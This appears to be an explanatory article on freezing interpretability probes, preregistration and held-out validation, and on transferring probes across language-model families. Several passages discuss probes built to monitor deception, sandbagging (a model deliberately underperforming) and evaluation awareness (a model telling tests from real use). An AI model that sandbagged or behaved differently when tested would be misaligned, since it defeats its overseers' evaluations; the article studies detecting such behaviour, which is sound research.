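# Freezing a Probe Before Testing It on New Models: Preregistration, Held-Out Validation and Transfer Across Model Families

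## What a probe is, and why a result on one model may not hold on the next

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a neural network's input or output from the numbers the network computes internally. For a language model, the property might be whether a statement is false or whether a user's request is harmful. Freezing a probe means fitting it on one model and then applying it unchanged to other models. Researchers who follow the practice strictly also write down in advance what they will measure and what will count as success (preregistration), and they test only on models that played no part in building the probe. Most of this work on language models dates from 2025 and 2026.

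Freezing a probe before testing it on new models addresses two problems. First, probe studies leave researchers so many choices that some analysis will usually look successful even when there is nothing to find. Second, every model has its own internal arrangement of numbers, so a probe that works well on one model may give meaningless scores on another.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and the model's layers update that vector one after another. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation.

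In a transformer, the architecture behind today's AI assistants, a layer adds to the vector it receives and does not replace it. Each layer has two parts: an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at its own position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the vector after layer ℓ as a sum, leaving out some rescaling steps:

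h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the vector that enters the first layer, and each bracket holds what one layer added. This running sum is the residual stream, and most probes take their input from it. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. A sentence of twenty tokens therefore has 640 places to attach a probe, one for each token at each layer.

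### The linear probe

The commonest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation x by a fixed weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant:

score = w · x + b

Suppose activations had only three numbers, and the probe had weights w = (0.8, −0.5, 0.3) and constant b = −0.2. A harmful request with activation (2, 1, −1) scores 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.6. A harmless one with activation (0.5, 2, 1) scores 0.4 − 1.0 + 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5. With a threshold at zero, the probe flags only the first request.

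To find w and b, researchers run examples with known labels through the model, save the activations and fit the classifier to them, usually by logistic regression. This does not change the model. Many researchers prefer a linear probe because it is limited. As *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) points out, it can succeed only if a flat boundary separates the two classes of activation, whereas a more flexible classifier may compute the answer itself. Even a successful linear probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

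### Training, validation and test data

We learn very little from a probe's score on its training examples. A linear probe on 4,096 numbers has more adjustable weights than most studies have examples. With 600 training examples, it can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that with so many dimensions, a probe can easily learn accidental correlations.

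Researchers therefore divide their labelled examples into three parts. They fit the probe's weights on the training set and use the validation set to choose between candidate probes, such as which layer to use or where to put the threshold. They use the test set only for the final score. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. For short attack prompts they had 1,928 examples for training, 483 for validation and 918 for testing, and no prompt appeared in more than one part. Near-copies can also leak information across the split. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026), a study of search relevance, put all the documents for a given query in a given language into the same part and scored the selected probe on the test data once.

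Probes are usually evaluated by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. For example, if three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and two harmless ones score 0.4 and −0.5, there are six pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. The harmful request scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

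*Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) gives the two usual reasons for choosing AUROC: it does not depend on a threshold, and it works with classes of unequal size. The first property can also be misleading. If every score on a new model rises by 3, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a monitor with its threshold at zero may now flag everybody.

### How 192 analyses produce ten false successes

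Someone who wants to probe a 32-layer model has to choose a layer, a token position and a type of probe. If they consider three positions (for example, the last token, the first token of the answer and an average over all tokens) and two types of probe, there are 32 × 3 × 2 = 192 possible analyses. Even if the activations contain no information about the property being probed for, each analysis has a 5% chance of passing a significance test at the 5% level, so the researcher can expect 192 × 0.05 = 9.6 passes by chance. A paper that reports only the best of these will appear to have found the property.

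Neighbouring layers hold very similar activations, so the 192 results are not independent. This does not lower the expected number of false passes, but it makes them cluster, so one dataset might produce none and the next thirty. Statistical corrections for multiple tests require an accurate count of the analyses the researcher ran or could have run.

Published searches can be larger than the one in the example. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes a search over three types of probe and three ways of handling tokens, as well as the layer. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) took activations from eight points inside every layer and ran more than 144,000 probe evaluations on vision and language models. They call the best location an "oracle", because identifying it requires looking at test performance.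 For language models, one fixed location at 60% of the network's depth recovered on average 86% of the oracle's advantage over the final layer. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to choose the layer in advance, but the team proposed that location after seeing where probes did well, so the 86% needs to be checked on new models.

Picking a layer by its test score can inflate the reported result, sometimes trivially and sometimes enough to reverse a finding. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured this effect on networks that process EEG, the electrical recordings of brain activity. Choosing the layer on test data instead of validation data raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 at most. In 9 of 36 comparisons, it changed the answer to the study's question of whether an inner layer beat the output layer. The effect was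 much smaller in *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), where it added between 0.001 and 0.019 to accuracy, depending on the task. Small test groups may explain part of the difference, since one of the EEG benchmarks has only four people in its test set. A reader who sees only the best layer's score cannot tell how much it was inflated.

Even the random starting point of training can change a probe's reported error. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs from 100 different starting points. For one design, the run that did best on validation data had a weighted test error of 0.035, while the run with the lowest test error had 0.018. A team that reported the second run would have roughly halved its error, though the two runs differed only in their starting point.

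Choosing on validation data prevents this leak, but a researcher who has seen a disappointing test score can still change the metric, drop awkward examples, or report only the target model on which the probe happened to work.

### Exploratory and confirmatory work

Statisticians have long distinguished exploratory analysis, which searches for a hypothesis, from confirmatory analysis, which takes a hypothesis fixed beforehand and tests it on data the researcher has not yet examined. The statistician John Tukey coined the term "exploratory data analysis", and according to *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026), the idea was that nobody should treat a promising exploratory result as established until later studies had confirmed it.

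Without exploration there would be no probe to freeze, and trying 192 combinations is a sensible way to find a good one. But it is misleading to report the best combination's score as if no others had been tried. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about prompts. A researcher who tries fifteen wordings before choosing one has done nothing wrong, but may have chosen it because it gave the expected pattern, so readers need to know about the other fourteen.

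Some recent papers state which of their analyses were planned in advance. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of networks that model fluid flow, labels every result confirmatory, exploratory or post hoc. A result is confirmatory if the rule was in a committed preregistration and the researchers applied it once to sealed data, exploratory if it came from an adaptive search, and post hoc if they chose the analysis after seeing the results it concerns. The post hoc label applies even when the data came from a confirmatory test. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) states in a single sentence that the researchers chose the main setting after examining a sweep over many settings.

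Fitting a probe and choosing its layer, token position and threshold are exploratory. Running the frozen probe on a new model can be confirmatory, as long as nobody adjusts anything after seeing the scores.

### Every model has its own coordinates

Suppose a researcher has done all this properly, and the probe scores an AUROC of 0.95 on untouched test data. The result holds for the model that supplied the activations. It implies nothing about any other model, and often the probe will not even fit. Researchers group models into families, such as Llama, Qwen or Gemma, whose members share a developer's architecture line and pretraining (the long first stage of training on general text). Width and depth differ between families and also within them, as figures from *What are They Thinking?* (2026) and *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) show:

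| Model | Developer | Layers | Width of residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Meta | 32 | 4,096 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral AI | 32 | 4,096 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Google | 42 | 3,584 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Alibaba | 28 | 3,584 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Alibaba | 36 | 2,048 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | OpenAI | 24 | 2,880 |

A probe with 4,096 weights can't be applied to an activation of 3,584 numbers. The same layer number can also fall at different relative depths, since layer 20 is near the end of GPT-OSS 20B but before the middle of Gemma 2 9B. Larger models don't always have more layers, either. The smaller of the two Qwen models has more than the larger one.

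A probe may still fail on a second model whose activations have the same number of dimensions. Training starts from random values, and nothing makes the first number in one model's activations represent the same thing as the first number in another's. For example, a second model could hold the same information as the one in the earlier three-number example, but with the third number moved to first place. The harmful request becomes (−1, 2, 1) and the harmless one (1, 0.5, 2). The unchanged probe now gives the harmful request −1.7 and the harmless one 0.95, so it ranks them the wrong way round. Putting the probe's weights in the new order, (0.3, 0.8, −0.5), would restore the original scores of 0.6 and −0.5, because only the order of the numbers had changed.

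Real models can differ by more than a change of order. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, point out that even residual streams of equal width can use different bases (sets of internal axes), so a probe fitted on one model's raw activations cannot simply be applied to another's. They also tested a way to match different models' coordinates, which often let a frozen probe work on another model. Barez and colleagues note that even within a single model, a probe from one stage of training gets worse when researchers apply it to another stage.

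Fitting a new probe on each model removes the coordinate mismatch, but how well the probes work still varies by family. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained separate probes on 20 models from five families and measured their error as 1 − AUROC. For probes that distinguished true statements from false ones, each doubling of model size multiplied the error by 0.76 in the Qwen3.5 family and by 0.93 in Ministral-3.

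### Why anyone wants to reuse a probe

Training a new probe for every model may be the safest course, and the main reason to try anything else is the work it takes. Someone has to label the examples, and subjects such as cyberattacks require experts, whom Kramár and colleagues used to label their attack prompts. Wu and Wei estimated that, on the true-or-false task, bringing a probe halfway from guessing to the best it can do on a given model takes from 240 labels for the largest Qwen2.5 model to 8,200 for the smallest. Getting close to the best takes many times more. Developers replace their models often, and each replacement means repeating the labelling, the search for a layer and the validation round.

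Probes are also used outside research. Google has put them into the public versions of Gemini to detect misuse, informed by experiments that Kramár and colleagues ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Probes are attractive because they are cheap to run. The model already computes its activations when it answers, so a probe adds only a little arithmetic. The team's best probes performed about as well as a separate language model given the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

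A company that uses such a monitor would like to carry it over to the next model. It needs some labelled examples from the new model to check whether the old probe still works, but fewer than it would need to train a new one. For each of their two safety datasets, Bakker and Louizos used 600 prompts to train a probe, 200 to choose its settings and 200 to test it.

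## What exactly is frozen: the weights, the recipe or the prediction

Researchers use "frozen" for at least four practices, which differ in how much stays the same between the model they fit the probe on (the source model) and the model they test it on (the target model).

| Practice | What stays fixed | What researchers do on the target model | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | Weights, preprocessing and threshold | Run the probe | Both models hold the property along the same direction, in the same coordinates |
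| Frozen probe with alignment | Weights | Translate the activations first, without using labels | Both models arrange the property alike once their coordinates match |
| Frozen recipe | The procedure for building a probe | Build a new probe from labelled examples | The method works again |
| Frozen prediction | A statement about the result | Measure it by any suitable method | The pattern occurs again |

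In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) kept everything fixed. Tsatsos fitted probes for harmful requests on four base models, which have had only pretraining, and ran them on later models trained from those bases, using the same layer, scaling and probe weights. This requires two models of the same width, which in practice usually means a model and its successors.

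Alignment extends the idea to models with different coordinates. In the earlier three-number example, the second model held the same numbers in a different order. Running unlabelled sentences through both models would reveal the new order, because the first number in one would rise and fall with the third number in the other. Bakker and Louizos do something similar by describing each activation by its distances to a shared set of example inputs, called anchors. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) instead fits a map between two models' activations, including which layers correspond. Passing the test is weaker evidence when the map is more flexible, because a large enough mapping network could compute the property itself.

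A frozen recipe produces different weights on every model. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt eight published lie-detection probes on a Llama model and two Gemma models, keeping each probe's original classifier type and its rule for which tokens to read. A frozen prediction doesn't require a probe. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) fixed both a recipe and the prediction that models settle on a wrong plus or minus sign late in the network. Such a prediction is more informative the more easily it could fail. If the effect were equally likely to peak at any layer, a prediction of "the last quarter" would succeed by chance on one model in four.

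A recipe fits new weights to each model, so it can pass even if two models represent the property in unrelated ways. It therefore tests whether a method works again on a new model, while a frozen probe, with or without alignment, tests whether two models represent the property in a way that the same probe can read.

For the same reason, a failed frozen probe does not show that the target lacks the information. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports a similar gap when the data changed. A deception probe had an AUROC of 0.606 on examples of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Probes trained directly on each of the three target datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950.

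### Choices that can unfreeze a probe

Even with fixed weights, a researcher still has to decide how to run the probe on a new model. If the test labels for that model influence any of these decisions, the probe is no longer fully frozen.

If the target model has more or fewer layers than the source, researchers need a rule for choosing the layer to probe, such as "the layer at 60% of depth". That rule uses no target labels, whereas trying every layer and reporting the best one requires them. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of probes for underspecified questions, reports the best layer for each held-out subject and treats those scores as upper bounds. This is acceptable when the finding is weak transfer, because picking the best layer can only make transfer look stronger.

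Choosing the layer on source data avoids the leak, but the chosen layer may work poorly on the new task. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes on cases where a text contradicts what the model learned in training, then applied them to a related task. On one test set, the AUROC was 0.98 at layer 28 and 0.53 at layer 22. Two rules based on source data both selected layer 20, where the AUROC was 0.63.

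**Token position.** In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), moving a probe from a line break at the end of the prompt to the last token of the answer choice raised its accuracy from about 93% to 99.2%. There was a good reason for the move, since the line break was the same in every prompt. Changing the position on the source model is ordinary exploration, but changing it on the target model because the scores improved uses the target's labels. The position can also change which probe scores best. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares ten probes, and the one that scores best just before the model starts to reason scores lower than another at the start of the reasoning.

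**Chat template.** Chat models use a fixed pattern of special markers around each message, and the pattern differs between developers. In tests by von Klinski and colleagues, a truth probe trained on bare statements scored 0.628 on lies told by Llama 3.3 70B in character, while a version trained on the same statements in chat format and read at the end of the model's turn scored 0.899. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that even adding unrelated instructions to the prompt produced probe directions that, at most layers, had little similarity to those from bare statements.

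Small formatting errors can do as much damage. Yen found that a probe performed at chance on a Mistral model, with an AUROC of 0.534, when the software had inserted the start-of-text token twice. Removing the duplicate changed both the selected layer and the score. Using the developer's official template requires no target labels, but trying several templates and keeping the one that scores best does.

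Researchers can also check the template without labels. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, compared the probability a model assigned to its own recorded replies under the right template and under a deliberately wrong one. The replies were clearly more probable under the right template for Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, but only slightly more probable for Mistral, so the check would be weak there.

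**Standardisation.** Before fitting a probe, researchers usually subtract each coordinate's mean μ and divide by its standard deviation σ, so that large numbers do not dominate:

score = Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ + b

On a new model, researchers can keep the source model's means (μ) and standard deviations (σ) or compute new ones. For a linear probe, using new means adds the same constant to every score, which doesn't change the AUROC but can make the old threshold unsuitable. Using new standard deviations changes the relative weight of the coordinates, so it can also change how the examples rank. Goyal and colleagues tried both options when they applied small neural-network probes to new kinds of lie in the same models. On three of the four test sets, the average AUROC differed between the two options by up to 0.03–0.04, and for one model by 0.11.

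Computing new statistics takes no labels but does take a batch of target data, so a probe that uses new statistics is no longer strictly frozen and becomes one with alignment. If a researcher selects the batch to be half harmful and half harmless, the statistics also depend indirectly on labels.

*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports the AUROC separately from the error rates at the carried-over threshold, because the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. It also compares that threshold with one reset on the target's harmless examples, which it calls an "oracle" because resetting it requires knowing which examples are harmless.

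A threshold can fail on new data even when the model stays the same. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one dataset, but they caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another dataset on the same models. Flagging a fixed share of traffic, such as the highest-scoring 1%, would need no labels, but it assumes harmful requests are about equally common everywhere.

**Choice among source probes.** A team with probes from several source models may test them all on the target and report the best. If five equally good probes have AUROCs that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best AUROC will on average exceed the mean by about 0.06. Bakker and Louizos avoid this inflation by testing each source probe on the other labelled source models, then testing only the best one on the target.

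### Reversing the sign

The most tempting adjustment is to invert a probe's output. In a 2026 test, a researcher trained deception probes on honest and deceptive role-play dialogues, then applied them to sandbagging data. Each of five small Llama and Gemma models had its own probe, so only the recipe was constant across models. Within each model, the probe's weights stayed fixed between the two datasets.

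All five probes ranked the sandbagging responses the wrong way round. Their AUROCs ran from 0.157 on Llama 3.1 8B to 0.273 on Gemma 2 9B. Multiplying every score by −1 turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, so the reversed AUROCs would be about 0.73 to 0.84. The researcher needed the sandbagging labels to know that a reversal would help, although the reversed results look like those of a working detector.

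Choosing the sign from the labels uses only one yes-or-no answer from them, but it doubles the false positive rate of a significance test, from 5% to 10%. It also makes failure impossible to see, because the better of A and 1 − A is never below 0.5.

Sampling error is a small part of the problem here, because with 512 honest and 420 deceptive responses, scores unrelated to the labels would usually give an AUROC within 0.04 of 0.5. The larger worry is that two sets of texts differ in many ways besides honesty, so an arbitrary direction may separate them. Yen tested random directions on 170 claims from the task described above, and at the last layer the middle 95% of directions had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91. Both 0.157 and its mirror image, 0.843, fall within that range, so on that set neither would be evidence that a direction tracks honesty. To tell whether the reversed scores on the sandbagging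 test are unusual, someone would have to score random directions on that test too.

Reversing the probe's sign also makes it fail on its original task. The Llama 3.1 8B probe scored about 0.94 on held-out role-play dialogues and would score about 0.06 with the sign reversed. Anyone using the probe to monitor for both kinds of deception would have to know which kind they were looking at before choosing a sign.

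After seeing 0.157 on Llama 3.1 8B, the researcher could have registered the prediction "reversed on the other four" and then tested those models. The prediction would have held on all four. If each sign were a coin toss, the chance of that would be 1 in 16, although the models were hardly independent, since all five processed the same texts. Agarwal and colleagues fixed the expected direction for each model in advance and counted a reversal as a miss.

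The subject matter alone would not have justified the prediction, because the deception probe in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* ranked sandbagging in the right direction, though poorly. A sign that worked on one dataset also may not work on the next. Von Klinski and colleagues tested a published probe built from the answers "Yes" and "No" to whether the model was being deceptive. Its developers had chosen the opposite of the obvious sign because of their own results. On new tests with Llama 3.3 70B, the probe's AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones ranged from 0.000 to 0.956.

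### Whether the prompt belongs to the instrument

A frozen recipe raises a further difficulty because it usually includes prompts that somebody had to write. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines probes for evaluation awareness, meaning a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Researchers build such a probe by taking the difference between the average activations on prompts that announce a test and those on prompts that describe ordinary use. They then compare scores across models, for instance to see whether larger models are more aware of being tested.

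Noël wrote six announcements of a test and six descriptions of ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs, all placed around the same task text. For each pair and each model, Noël built a direction and tested it on 400 separate items. Following earlier studies, Noël scored each direction by its largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer, and so used the test labels to choose both the sign and the layer.

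The main comparison used four Qwen2.5 models. These three results share one announcement of a test and differ only in the description of ordinary use:

| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
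| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Awareness appears to rise with model size, fall with it, or do neither, depending on the wording. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Four models are very few for a correlation, so Noël split the test items into halves and computed each trend on each half. The two sets of trends had a correlation of 0.78, so the trend for a given wording is repeatable.

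The directions also depended on the wording of the prompts. Two directions built from the same pair of prompts on different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction. Directions built from different pairs of prompts had a similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

Noël then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from each source. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8%. Much of the rest arose because the models' ranking changed from prompt to prompt, which adding test items cannot fix. In a second analysis, Noël varied details that published descriptions leave out, such as whether to drop the start-of-text token or which line endings to use. These accounted for 27.5% of the variation, more than any other source. Differences between models accounted for more of the variation in two other families, 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in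 OLMo-2, so 0.8% is not a general figure.

One objection is that Noël wrote unusually varied prompts. But all of them are plausible descriptions of a test or of ordinary use, and swapping one for another reversed the conclusion. This directly measured effect is more persuasive than Noël's reply that the range includes the correlations from two earlier studies, which disagreed about the sign, because a range from −0.99 to +0.94 contains nearly every possible correlation.

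The prompt is therefore part of the instrument. The weights of a frozen probe already reflect the prompt's effect on the fit, but a frozen recipe must include the exact prompt text, because new wording produces a different probe.

Fixing a prompt's wording makes a result repeatable but not general. A team that committed to the "private chat" prompt could follow its plan and confirm on fresh test items that awareness falls with model size, while a team that committed to the "agent" prompt could follow its own plan and confirm that awareness rises. It is better to commit to several wordings in advance and report the result for each. Noël estimates that ranking models reliably takes about nine wordings, assuming the models differ as much as published scores imply. With the smaller differences measured among the Qwen2.5 models, no number of wordings would be enough.

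### What a frozen probe file should contain

Someone who did not build the probe should be able to run it without making any of these choices again. The file therefore needs:

- the exact version of the source model and its numerical precision;
- the full text of every prompt, the chat template, and the rules for start-of-text tokens, line endings and truncation;
- the layer, how the layers are numbered, and the rule for finding the matching layer in a deeper or shallower model;
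- the token position, or the set of tokens to average over;
- the means and standard deviations for standardisation, and whether to keep or recompute them on a new model;
- the weights and the constant, with a statement of which class should score higher;
- the threshold and the data that set it;
- the alignment method and its unlabelled texts, if there is one;
- the rule for choosing between source probes, if there are several.

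Freezing a recipe means fixing the fitting code, the training examples and the random seeds instead of the weights. The layer numbering needs care because common software returns the last layer's activations after an extra normalisation step. In Yen's Qwen model, this put the last layer's activations on a different scale from those of the layer before it.

The file should also include a few sample inputs with their expected scores, so that a new user can check the setup on the source model before moving to the target. Saved weights were useful to Yen, who lost the intermediate data from an earlier run and had to regenerate it. The old probes' AUROCs on the new activations were within 0.03 of their earlier values.

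## Committing the analysis before the confirmatory run

Even with a frozen probe, a researcher can change the metric or leave out models after seeing the scores. Preregistration makes such changes visible by creating a dated record of the hypotheses, measures, exclusion rules and the result that will count as a pass, before anyone has seen the confirmatory data. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes two public registries, OSF and AsPredicted, where researchers fill in a form and receive a time-stamped document. They can publish it at once or keep it private until the study is finished.

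In a registered report, reviewers judge the plan before there are any results, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the outcome. An ordinary preregistration has no reviewer, and its author can quietly drop the study if the prediction fails.

Preregistration also fixes the research question in advance, which a held-out test set cannot do. Hofman and colleagues give the example of predicting how often people will repost a social media message. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten reposts can be right almost 100% of the time, but so few posts reach ten that a model that always answered "no" would also be right nearly every time. If the model has to predict the number of reposts, it explains only about 35% of the variation. A team could try both versions on its validation data and publish the more flattering one without misusing the test set.

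### From clinical trials to machine learning

Preregistration has a long history in clinical trials and psychology, and it spread as researchers in several fields found they could not reproduce published results. According to Hofman and colleagues, it was widespread in experimental psychology, medicine and economics by 2023. Machine learning came to it later. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, hosted a preregistration workshop. Lu (2026) recounts in *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* that the workshop and its successor followed the registered-report model, in which reviewers assess each experimental protocol before results exist.

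Hofman and colleagues proposed a lighter form of preregistration with two stages. Before training anything, researchers fill in a first form with the question, the outcome, the inputs, the data split, the metrics and the baselines. After training and validation, but before opening the test set, they fill in a second form with the finished model, its settings and random seeds, any earlier access to the test data, and any changes to the first form. This suits frozen probes well, because researchers would complete the first form before fitting the probe and attach the second to the frozen file just before testing it on the target models.

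The team watched six PhD students use the forms on a practice problem, predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several needed reminding to commit to one plan instead of listing options. One student decided during training that a different way of filling in missing answers would be better, but kept to the registered one. The researchers asked what each student would do after a disappointing test score. Half described steps, such as retuning the model and testing again, that would make the final score unreliable unless the student reported those steps in full. Five of the six still thought the procedure was valuable.

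In the interpretability studies of 2026, researchers mostly commit their plans to git, a system that records successive versions of files, instead of using preregistration registries.

### How far defensible choices can change a finding

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much a finding about a model's internals depends on the analyst's settings. The study examined circuits rather than probes. A circuit is a subset of a network's internal connections that is supposed to produce some behaviour, and the software that searches for circuits has many options. Mahale used one circuit-search library on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, with the standard task of completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

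Mahale varied seven choices, including the search objective, the method of disabling a connection and the measure of success, and took every option from a published implementation. One of the seven search objectives crashed on every run, which left 1,320 runs. Combining each run with four evaluation metrics and three size thresholds gave 15,840 complete analyses. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a short finding that gave its main location (early, middle or late layers) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed).

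Mahale's flip rate is the chance that two different analyses, drawn at random from the 7,561, give different findings. If n_c analyses give finding c, and there are N analyses altogether, the rate is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / N(N − 1)

For example, suppose two analyses out of four give "early", one gives "middle" and one gives "late". Only one of the six pairs agrees, so F is 5/6, or 0.83. In Mahale's data, 41.1% of analyses gave "early layers, distributed", 28.5% gave "late layers, sparse", and the rest were spread over seven other findings, so F was 0.73.

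A flip here means that two analyses gave different results, not necessarily opposite ones. "Late layers, sparse" and "late layers, moderate" count as different, though they agree on location. On location alone, 47.9% of the analyses pointed to early layers and 43.6% to late ones. The chance that a random pair contains one of each is 2 × 0.479 × 0.436, or about 42%, which is the closest estimate of a reversal rate in the data.

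Much of the 0.73 also comes from differences in circuit size, since different settings select anywhere from 10 to 10,000 connections. Among circuits of the same size, the flip rate falls to 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of matching size, so the search does better than chance. Mahale had registered 0.20 as the threshold above which the findings would count as unstable. The 0.27 rate still exceeds that threshold, but by much less than 0.73 does. The result also comes from one small model and one task.

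Standardising any single choice helped little. Fixing the evaluation metric, the most influential choice, only lowered the overall rate to 0.59. Using respectable settings, an analyst could have found the behaviour in early or late layers, whichever they hoped for. As with Noël's prompts, a plan that fixed only one group of settings would have hidden this disagreement. Mahale registered the entire grid and drafted two abstracts beforehand, one for each possible outcome.

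### A full record: the sign-error study

Agarwal and colleagues' study of sign errors, mentioned earlier, provides an example of a detailed preregistration. They gave five language models two kinds of problem, determinants of 4×4 matrices and integration by parts. Sometimes a model gets one plus or minus sign wrong but does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. The team wanted to know which layers produce the sign, and whether changing the activations there would change it.

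They first collected 1,000 cases for discovery, some with the wrong sign and some with the right one. From these they chose, for each model separately, the layers that pushed hardest towards the sign the model wrote and a direction in the residual stream that separates minus from plus. In Llama 3.3 70B, for example, the layers were 77 and 79 out of 80, and in Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, they were 37 and 39 out of 40.

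Between 31 August and 15 September 2026 the team froze six planning documents, one for each model and an additional one for Llama's integration problems. Agarwal and colleagues put three things into each git commit: the plan, the chosen layers, and the held-out cases themselves, so that nobody could later swap the test data. There were 2,253 held-out cases altogether. Each model's main document made six predictions, which varied a little between models:

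1. The wrong sign takes the lead late in the network.
2. The chosen layers push towards the sign the model wrote.
3. Plus and minus cases fall on the expected sides of the direction.
4. Removing the direction weakens the written sign.
5. The sign signal also affects correct answers in the expected way.
6. Steering changes the sign in error cases, while a random direction of the same size does not.

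To test steering, the team replayed the model's own solution up to the sign, subtracted the direction from the activations at two layers, and checked whether the opposite sign had become more likely. Most predictions had a numeric pass mark. For example, steering Mistral Small at full strength had to flip at least 20% of the determinant errors, and it flipped 46 of 80.

The last two columns of the table give the share of held-out errors that steering flipped, counting only the errors where the model had written a minus.

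| Model | Main plan frozen | Met | Near miss | Missed | Determinants | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31 August | 6 | 0 | 0 | 35% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31 August | 5 | 0 | 1 | 24% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13 September | 1 | 4 | 0 | 41% | 54% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 14 September | 5 | 1 | 0 | 34% | 70% |
| Phi-4 14B | 15 September | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4% | 4% |

The flip rates range from 4% to 93% across the ten combinations of model and task, although the 93% is 13 of only 14 cases. The random direction flipped 1 case in 923 across the discovery and held-out cases combined.

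The team predicted in its plan that steering would fail on Phi-4, flipping no more than 10% of the errors, and about 4% flipped. The prediction was informative because the sign arose late in the network more consistently in Phi-4 than in any other model. Knowing where the sign came from was evidently not enough to change it. But the team had already studied Phi-4's discovery cases when it wrote the plan, so only the test cases were held out, not the model.

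The team made six predictions for each of five models, thirty in total. On the day it froze the Gemma plan, before measuring anything, it withdrew the pass mark for the fifth prediction and disclosed the change. Of the remaining 29 predictions, 23 met their pass marks. The team set twelve more pass marks in a separate document for Llama's integration problems, and the results met eleven.

The score of 23 out of 29 includes a Llama steering test that Agarwal and colleagues added after freezing the plan and labelled exploratory. Without it, the score is 22 out of 28. The predictions also differ in difficulty, since some require a particular percentage while others only require an effect in the right direction. Phi-4 and Mistral Small had very similar results on the first prediction, both passing on determinants and narrowly missing on integration. But Phi-4's plan had a rule for pooling the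 tasks, so its result counts as met and Mistral Small's as a near miss.

The plans were also not independent of each other. When the team wrote the Gemma, Mistral and Phi-4 plans, it already had held-out results from Qwen, and it says it used lessons from earlier models to set sensible marks. This doesn't leak the data that the later plans were predicting, but it means that 23 out of 29 is not an estimate of how often such predictions would succeed on a model the team knew nothing about.

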